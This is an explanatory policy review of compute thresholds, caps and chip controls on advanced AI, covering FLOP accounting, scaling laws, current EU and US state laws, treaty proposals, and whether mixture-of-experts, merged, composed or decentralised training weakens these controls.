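# Compute controls on advanced AI and whether modular architectures weaken them

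## What training compute is and how it can be controlled

Compute controls are rules that limit or oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through the computation used to train it. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. An outsider can count the chips and estimate how many operations they perform before anyone knows what the finished model can do. In the European Union, California and New York, developers who train a model with more than a set number of operations take on legal duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The United States also restricts exports of the chips.

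Researchers who favour these rules regard computation as the best early signal of a powerful model available to regulators. Critics answer that the signal is becoming less reliable, and some argue that developers can assemble capable AI from separately trained or combined parts, none of which needs a training run big enough to attract attention. Judging that argument requires being clear about what a regulator counts and what "parts" means, since people use "modular" for at least four different things.

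### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer feeds the model text cut into tokens (short words or pieces of words), compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly each time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for fractional numbers. FLOP/s measures the speed of hardware in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100 chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. The chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in European law.

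There are two standard ways to estimate the total. Someone who knows the hardware multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for language models. The chips fall short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data to move through memory and for earlier calculations to finish.

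Someone who knows the model can use a different shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. The shortcut leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, and that part grows with the length of the text. The omission rarely matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed count (4.06 × 10^25 FLOP).

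The word "parameters" in that formula hides a trap. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture of experts: a single model divided into sub-networks, with each token passing through only a few of them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active parameters (those that process any one token) and 14.8 trillion training tokens. An idle parameter costs no arithmetic, so only the active ones belong in the formula, as Erben and colleagues also advise:

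6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times the correct figure. That would put the model at six times the European threshold instead of a third of it, so the choice of parameter count decides whether the model falls under the strictest duties. The mistake is easy to make because the short formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses the total number of parameters, and readers can miss that the Commission offers it only for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter.

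The hardware method provides a check on both figures. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training, the main and longest stage, on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 matches the H100's peak speed for this kind of work, which the Commission puts at 989 trillion FLOP/s in its worked examples. Spreading 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP over those hours gives about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the peak, which is well inside the usual range. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format with a peak about twice as high, and utilisation measured against that peak is 17%, a little below the range. The figure of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP is too high, because even at 100% of the 8-bit peak, that many chip-hours could not have produced more than 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

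Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask developers for both estimates so that they can make this kind of comparison. Outsiders who must guess some of the inputs should expect the two methods to differ by up to a factor of two. The Commission asks developers, who know their own inputs, for an estimate accurate to within 30%. Errors of this size matter for a model close to a legal threshold but hardly matter for one ten times above or below it.

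Deciding which compute to count is harder than calculating the total. The EU's AI Act uses cumulative compute, which covers every activity meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning on selected examples and generating synthetic training data. The Commission excludes evaluation runs and experiments whose only benefit is what staff learn from them. It counts the compute used to train models whose weights a developer merges, but not the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. For DeepSeek-V3, the stages after pre-training added less than 5% to the chip-hours.

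Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the known statistical laws relate performance to pre-training compute alone, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that developers fine-tune the same model too often for remeasuring to be practical. But post-training can now take a much larger share. Erben and colleagues put it at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek released a month after V3. Even a count that included post-training could still miss large improvements. Heim and Koessler report that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. When such a technique uses few FLOP, including them barely changes the total.

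### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

The reason to count operations at all is a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and recorded the loss of each one, a measure of its error in predicting the next token. They then fitted a formula:

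L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model grows and trains on more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as the budget grows, both should increase in roughly equal proportion. They trained their Chinchilla model on 20 tokens per parameter, which has become the rule of thumb.

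The fitted numbers needed a correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with Chinchilla itself, and came with error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding in the published text made matters worse. The corrected formula is

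L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

and it brings the best ratio back to around 20. A later re-examination, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also found the guidance robust.

If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between model size and training data, both reducible terms of the loss shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is training compute. With the corrected values the exponent is −0.178, and 10^−0.178 is 0.66, so ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. The original values, unrounded, give 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute.

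By the same arithmetic, if a training run is split into ten models that each get a tenth of the compute, each will have about 40 to 50% more reducible loss than one model that gets all of it. The formula describes one model trained as a whole, so experiments are needed to find out whether combining the ten can make up the difference.

The formula also predicts only loss, whereas regulators care about what a model can do. On the corrected fit, predicted loss falls only from 1.91 at 10^25 FLOP to 1.88 at 10^26 (an extrapolation far beyond the training runs used for the fit), and those two numbers don't show what the larger model could do that the smaller could not. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on a single task. Compute is therefore of limited help to a regulator worried about a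 particular ability, such as automated hacking.

Developers also depart from the best division on purpose. Many train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the result is cheap to run. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. If the corrected formula holds that far out, which is doubtful, this model's reducible loss is more than twice what the best division of the same 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP could have achieved. So two models with equal training compute can differ a good deal in quality even with the same algorithms.

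### Thresholds, caps, chips and clusters

Regulators can set rules based on a model's FLOP count or on the hardware used to train it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which duties begin. A compute cap is an amount above which training is forbidden. Researchers have proposed caps, but none of the laws in the table below contains one. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would be evaluated, and the results would determine which precautions the developer must take. If the threshold is too low, developers do some unnecessary paperwork and testing. A cap has no evaluation step, so whoever sets it has to judge the danger from the FLOP count alone.

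Chip controls limit who may buy, hold or remotely use advanced AI chips. Registration lets owners keep their chips but requires them to report large clusters to the government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required such reports for clusters above a threshold in operations per second, and set a separate threshold for training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest a public database of large clusters and identity checks on big customers of cloud providers as ways to find undeclared training runs.

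The amount of training compute a cluster can supply depends on how long it runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months. At the speed it achieved, the same cluster would need about five and a half months to reach 10^25 FLOP and four and a half years to reach 10^26. A rule about clusters therefore covers any cluster that could train a large model, even if it never does or only runs finished models. A training compute threshold targets large training runs more precisely, but it depends on the developer's own declaration unless someone can check the hardware.

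| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
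| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notify the government; share results of adversarial testing; report on the security of the weights | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |

Crossing the European threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's non-binding guidelines set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model counts as general-purpose.

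New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that closely tracks California's statute in many respects, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* confirms that the thresholds are the same, including a second test of $500 million in annual revenue that reserves the heavier duties for large companies. New York counts the compute used in the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. Illinois will follow at the start of 2027 with a similar law, SB 315, that adds independent audits, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the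 way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Four meanings of "modular"

Thresholds and caps apply to a model, so they depend on what counts as one. For the purposes of a threshold, a mixture of experts is one model with one training run. Much of the confusion about modular AI comes from its name, which suggests a team of specialists that were trained separately and could be swapped in and out. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes the design as dividing certain layers inside a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) into sub-networks and routing each token to a subset of them. In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers have this form. Each of the 58 contains one shared expert that every token uses and 256 others, from which a small scoring function called the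 router picks eight for each token. DeepSeek trained all of these nearly 15,000 experts together with the router in a single run, and its engineers wrote special communication software because the chips holding different experts exchange data constantly.

A mixture of experts needs less training compute to reach a given level of performance. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V3 beat the dense Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute. Sparse activation does not explain the whole difference, since the two companies also used different data and training methods. Still, a regulator who set a compute threshold based on the performance of dense models would now find comparable models below it. These models fall below the threshold because their training is more efficient, not because splitting them into modules keeps compute from being counted.

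The word "modular" better fits separately trained experts. One or more developers train several models independently and join them later, either by placing a router in front of them or by model merging, which combines their weights into one new model. No single run has to be large, so whether the result passes a compute threshold depends on whether the law adds the runs together. Erben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of merging. Developers routinely average several snapshots from one training run, which is ordinary training with a smoothing step. Only merging models trained on different data brings in compute from other runs.

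In a composed system, several models and tools work together at run time, and each model keeps its own weights. For example, one model might plan a task, hand the programming to another and look things up with a search engine. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond that, including calls to other models, and they note that regulators have not yet settled where to draw the line between the two. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of models that only answer side by side, with a router or filter choosing among them, because no parameters change. They also think it unlikely that such an ensemble has high-impact capabilities if none of its members does. That seems reasonable for a system that picks the best of several answers, but it is less obvious for one whose members divide a long job between them and check each other's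 work.

Training can also be spread over several sites that exchange updates only occasionally, which is called low-communication training. The model can have any architecture, whether dense, a mixture of experts, or one expert among several that a developer plans to join later. Total compute is still the number of chips multiplied by time, speed and utilisation, whether the chips are in one building or ten, so a threshold or cap applies as before. Cluster registration is harder to apply because each site may be too small to require reporting. Conversely, a model with many experts can be trained in one place, as DeepSeek-V3 was, with thousands of experts trained on a single cluster.

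## The case for governing AI through compute

Regulators could try to oversee AI through any of the things developers need: data, algorithms, skilled people or computation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that they could do this best through computation. Its 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, differ widely on which controls, if any, would be desirable.

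The case for governing AI through compute starts with how much developers will pay for computation. Between 2010 and early 2023, the training compute of notable models doubled about every six months. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips. They kept buying because bigger training runs reliably produced better models.

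### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because a large training run needs an industrial site. AI supercomputers contain tens of thousands of chips, and the data centres around them can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A regulator can therefore use satellite images, building permits and power records to work out who could train a large model, without help from developers. These sources don't reveal what the chips are doing, however. Most large data centres mainly do ordinary computing, and a regulator has to ask the owner which customers are training which models.

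Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep other people from using them, if necessary by disconnecting the network. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them once they are published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Because compute is excludable, a regulator can attach conditions to access. It can forbid a sale, or order a cloud company to drop a customer who trains models without reporting it.

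Compute can be measured, so a law can set a numerical threshold, and a developer can tell in advance whether a planned model will exceed it. A regulator can also check the amount of compute a developer declares against the developer's hardware. Nobody can measure talent this way. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

Very few companies supply the hardware. In 2024, TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre processors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the same bottlenecks and one more, the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, which only three firms make. The nuclear industry is less concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls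 has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A regulator could therefore track most new chips by getting sales records from a handful of firms.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They give no "high" ratings to data, algorithms or talent, and they rate the finished model "low" on both detectability and quantifiability.

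Different rules rely on different properties of compute. The thresholds in European, Californian and New York law rest almost entirely on quantifiability, since developers calculate their own training compute and report it. Export controls depend on excludability and on the small number of suppliers. A ban on large training runs needs all four properties, because someone has to find the chips, measure how much computation they perform and be able to switch them off.

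Most industries face rules about how people use a product. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules for AI as well, but give two reasons why they would not be enough. First, a single copy of a model runs on modest hardware, so a regulator can't reliably find every copy, especially a stolen one. Second, even small-scale use can cause great harm. Someone who gets a model to design a pathogen can pass the design on to people who have never used the model.

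### Compute as a filter

These properties support two quite different policies: a filter that selects models for evaluation and a cap that forbids training. Writers use the phrase "compute threshold" for both, so readers can easily confuse an argument for one with an argument for the other.

Heim and Koessler defend the filter but concede the main objection to it, that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's loss, loss with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They still favour compute because the better measures arrive too late. Capability evaluations need a trained model, and nobody knows before a model's release how many people will use it. Developers have to budget for compute before training begins, so a company that knows it will cross the threshold can notify the government and protect the weights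 from the first day.

They conclude from this that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties. If tests find little danger in a model above the threshold, its developer can drop the precautions. Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds as a first check. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and looks more closely only if it does. The EU requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

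A compute-based filter also spares small developers, at least for a while. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26 FLOP. They also cited a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years, and many more organisations would be able to afford it.

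The right compute threshold can rise or fall. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let smaller training runs produce more capable models. Regulators may want to raise it if models above it turn out to be harmless, or if so many small firms cross it that nobody can supervise them all. Belfield expects governments to raise their thresholds over time so that only a few leading systems are affected. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups monitoring developments between them.

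Using a compute threshold to select models for examination is only as useful as the examination itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate functions and treats none as a substitute for another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers cannot fully understand the risks of their models on their own. It favours outside evaluators because they are more numerous and varied than any company's staff and have no commercial ties to the company. Companies' terms of service often forbid such research, so the report discusses legal protection for the people who do it.

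The requirements attached to a filter can also become stricter over time. In Belfield's scheme, companies would at first have to notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as organisers of rocket launches already do. Companies that refuse would lose access to the most advanced chips. This goes well beyond current law, but the regulator would still judge each run on evidence about that run.

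### Compute as a cap

Supporters of a compute cap would forbid any training run above it, regardless of the developer's safety case. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of hardware controls, tracking systems and laws that would stop training runs above a limit. They rejected evaluations of dangerous capabilities as the trigger because evaluators cannot test for a failure nobody has foreseen. Broader evaluations would still help to set the limit, which regulators could lower if a new model matched the performance of earlier ones with less compute.

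Scher and colleagues (2025) go further and draft a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In Barnett's outline of it in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would forbid training above a limit and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes the limit less effective, and let other states verify all of this. People could keep using existing models.

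Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only four give figures for their limits. The others focus on verification and leave the limits open. The four are the two proposals above, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Aguirre.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans processing speeds above | Licenses or monitors speeds above |
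|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues looks firmer than their wording. They give 10^25 FLOP as an example of the figures in regulatory proposals and describe it as a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny. But Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so he may know that they meant it as a ban.

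The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues' limit is less than a third of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 in 2024, so their treaty would forbid a training run of that size. Under the highest limit, a licensed developer could train a model with ten times the compute of the European threshold. People who agree that some training is too dangerous to allow evidently disagree widely about where the danger begins.

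The limits on processing speed reinforce the limits on training. A system running at Miotti and colleagues' maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, even with no idle time. At Aguirre's maximum it would take about four months. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues forbid, although they would pass 10^22, where monitoring begins, in about a week. Under the Scher and Miotti proposals, anyone who respects the hardware limit will therefore find it hard to exceed the training cap by accident or quickly, provided all the training happens on one cluster.

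### Why restrain training and not use?

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, offers the most explicit argument here for putting the limit on training. His paper asks whether governments could still halt AI development later if they came to believe they had to. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 AI chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards.
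2. To control the use of a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even very small clusters. To control training, they only need to monitor large ones.
3. Nobody can reliably undo the training. Developers normally spread copies of the weights over many chips and save many intermediate versions, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. A state that deleted every copy could not prove it to its rivals.
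4. Governments that want to keep the option of restraint should therefore prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model in the first place.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, could substantially help to develop another model that does, or could be modified to do either. The last two criteria make the definition broad, because a model might qualify through its skill at AI research long before it could hurt anyone itself.

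The contrast between training and use is weaker for harms that need many copies of a model than for harms that need only one, such as the design of a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues point out that serving a popular model takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres, and that most AI computation already goes into running models. A company that wanted thousands of copies to do AI research around the clock would also need a large cluster, which a regulator could watch. Barnett accepts a similar point about models that become dangerous only after long computation at run time.

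The point about deletion is harder to rebut because it holds however many chips a model needs, though it does depend on timing. Barnett would let people keep running today's models because he thinks they aren't catastrophically dangerous. If he is wrong about one of them, a cap on training comes too late for that model, and governments face the harder job of monitoring its use.

He says a training threshold is effective only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and the models developers can train below the threshold remain non-dangerous.

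How modular AI would threaten a cap depends on which of these conditions it undermines. Low-communication training threatens the condition about clusters because a developer could spread one large run over many small sites. Composed systems threaten the condition about smaller models because several permitted models together might do what a forbidden one could. Separately trained experts threaten both conditions, since each run could be small enough to escape monitoring while the joined model might be dangerous. A mixture of experts trained in one place leaves the condition about clusters intact. Like any other gain in efficiency, it only makes a given limit less strict.

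Governments could respond by lowering the limit or monitoring smaller clusters, but Barnett expects each step to make the regime more intrusive. He thinks advances in distributed training are hard to reverse, and progress in algorithms almost impossible.

### What each version has to get right

Both camps agree that compute is an indirect measure of danger, but they disagree about what rules it can justify. Under Heim and Koessler's rule, a crude measure should trigger only provisional duties, not a permanent ban. Supporters of a cap reply that evaluations might miss the danger, and that even a correct evaluation comes after the dangerous model exists. The choice depends largely on whether a developer can safely contain a model that fails its tests. If it can keep the weights secure and shelve the model, a compute threshold that triggers good evaluations may be enough. If thieves can take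 the weights, or a rival government won't believe they are secure, the case for acting before training is much stronger.

The two policies also differ in how much error they can tolerate. A filter does little damage if it catches a harmless model, and if it misses a dangerous one, regulators may have another way to catch it, such as the European Commission's power of designation. The modest conclusions in the case for compute are that governments should know about the largest training runs early, developers should test the resulting models, and regulators should spend their time on a small number of companies. These conclusions would still hold if the threshold were wrong by a factor of ten, as long as someone reviewed it every year or two, but not if dangerous models regularly came from small training runs.

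A cap meant to prevent catastrophe has much less room for error, because a single missed model could defeat its purpose. The cap has to be below the level at which danger begins, which nobody knows, and it has to keep falling as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites, a tenfold safety margin lasts about two years. As the cap falls, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten identify this task as the first part of such a regime to become unworkable.

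How long the cap lasts therefore matters a lot. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe their pause as temporary, and a ban of a few months could rely on the chips and methods that exist when it begins. For a longer ban, Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well. They would then be trying to control the spread of ideas, which Sastry and colleagues wanted to avoid by focusing on compute.

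## The case that compute controls fail or misfire

Critics of compute controls raise three independent objections. Training compute may be a poor measure of danger. Developers may be able to assemble a dangerous system without any large training run. And governments may be unable to control computing at all, or may gain too much power by trying.

### Compute as a poor measure of risk

A compute threshold identifies the right models if more training compute reliably brings more capability and more capability reliably brings more risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker disputes both premises and concludes that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker then led Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that develops language models.

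Hooker's evidence against the link between compute and capability is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker credits better data and methods. Developers remove duplicate text from the training data, fine-tune models on instructions and let them use tools, all of which can improve performance with little extra training compute.

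These comparisons are based on parameter counts, though, while the laws measure the operations used in training. A model with a twentieth of the parameters needs as much training compute if it trains on twenty times as much text, and small models are often trained this heavily. So the examples show that size is a bad guide to capability, but they don't show how much compute the smaller models saved. Hooker's case is stronger if the compute needed for a fixed capability is falling fast.

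Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can justify 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over some other figure. A threshold that is too high has little effect. In mid-2024 no deployed model exceeded the American threshold, and she expected only a handful to exceed the European one. It now looks more likely that the thresholds will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, with the number rising faster each year.

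Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer based partly on Hooker's essay, mainly disputes the link between capability and risk. It compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, when the same wattage might run a refrigerator or flow through a dangling live wire. A language model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar model that summarises patients' notes. A model trained on toxic or private data can do harm however little compute went into it, while extra safety training can make a capable model less dangerous. Hooker accepts that some harms grow with scale, since larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data. But these harms appear in models far below the legal thresholds, so she wants governments to say which future risks the thresholds are meant to catch.

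In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche argue that a FLOP threshold breaks the legal principle that a law should address a risk without favouring one technical design over another. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe and had support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. They expect the threshold to err in both directions. A harmless model may cross 10^25 FLOP, and under the AI Act, challenges to the resulting presumption of systemic risk are expected to succeed only "exceptionally". A small model distilled from a dangerous large one may also be dangerous but fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, companies and officials spend their time calculating FLOP instead of assessing whether the model is dangerous.

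Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a simple, technologically neutral alternative that is harder to game. This measure would suit harms that grow with the number of people exposed, but not harms that a single user can cause, and users can be counted only after release.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists three established defects of training compute as a measure:

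- Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute.
- Algorithms improve so quickly that thresholds may need very frequent updates.
- Training compute takes no account of how companies distribute a model or how widely people adopt it.

The report says the problem is getting worse because developers are shifting compute from training to running models, and because distillation and synthetic data make compute harder to account for. Yet it concludes only that regulators should not use training compute alone, and that training compute may work best as a low-effort initial filter.

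Defenders of the filter accept most of these criticisms. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that thresholds do little about racial bias or non-consensual sexual imagery. It defends them as a way to choose which models to test for dangerous abilities that no model has yet shown. It assumes that such abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Without a threshold, every new model would need expensive tests that many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because regulators can use both.

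This is a good answer when a danger first appears. It helps much less a few years later, when better algorithms may have given models below the threshold the same ability, a problem Transformer acknowledges it does not address. The answer also does not work as a defense of a compute cap.

Hooker would replace fixed figures with a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, combined with an index of several risk measures. That would limit growth in the number of regulated models. But a developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be regulated, so regulators would lose the early warning that makes compute attractive as a measure. A percentile would also exempt most models even in a year when most of them were dangerous.

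### Capability assembled from parts

Even if training compute were a good guide to the danger of a single model, a regulator who looked at models one by one might miss what they can do together. The argument runs:

1. A group of AI systems with complementary skills can do things that none of its members can do alone.
2. Developers can train each member with a modest amount of compute.
3. Compute thresholds and caps apply to individual models or training runs.
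4. A group of permitted models could therefore reach a capability that the rule was supposed to catch.

Eric Drexler argued for the first premise in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), four years before President Biden's executive order introduced its compute threshold. He argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many coordinated AI services, each with a bounded task, than from a single all-purpose agent. He was writing about the form advanced AI would take, so anyone who uses his work against thresholds has to supply the other premises.

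*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) takes up Drexler's idea. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this level of ability may first appear in a network of agents that individually fall short of it. For example, an agent writing a financial report might have a second agent find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them with code, then combine the results.

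They expect economics to push AI in this direction, because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses will often choose a cheaper specialist that is good enough. Shared communication protocols make it easier for agents from different developers to find and use one another. The network could suddenly become much more capable if someone introduced a better orchestrator, a program that divides up the work and assigns it. Tests of individual models might not reveal this gain, because none of the models would have changed.

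Tomašev and colleagues discuss regulation at length, but their main concern is how agents interact. Their proposed defences include cryptographic identities tied to legal owners, liability rules, insurance and automatic brakes on runaway activity. Their summary of these defences does not list a limit on training compute.

The hypothesis also does not require the agents to come from small training runs. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one base model, which could be large enough to cross a threshold on its own. They expect the group's intelligence to depend partly on the computation available to run it, so regulators could still monitor chips. They also suggest that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can inspect transactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside one model. Their paper strongly challenges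 the practice of testing models in isolation, but it is a weaker challenge to compute controls.

Advocates of decentralised training come closer to the second premise. In ordinary training, adjusting an early layer of a model requires information from all the later ones, so the chips have to exchange data constantly. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) divides the model into blocks and trains each one to predict the correct text from a version with added noise, with a different range of noise for each block. A worker can train one block without holding the others, and the finished blocks run in sequence as one model.

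Toth and Oprisa, of Spheroid Labs, present BlockTrain as a way for people to train AI without depending on hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centres. They do not present it as a way around regulation, and their training experiments are small. As with other training spread over several sites, a law can still be based on the total compute, but regulators would have to find all the machines involved.

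Kembery's (2024) Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that current policy is based on the assumption that capable models need large, expensive and easily tracked clusters. It names five trends that undermine this assumption: smaller models, hidden training, improvements made after training, decentralised processes and openly released weights. Kembery still expects compute to be an important tool for governing the largest models, but would add controls on access to models, oversight of decentralised hardware and better information security.

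*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that proposals requiring data centres to verify their customers' identities generally use compute thresholds to decide which customers to check. For example, SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied the checks only to customers using enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. If a developer divided a training run among several providers, it might use too little compute at each one to be checked.

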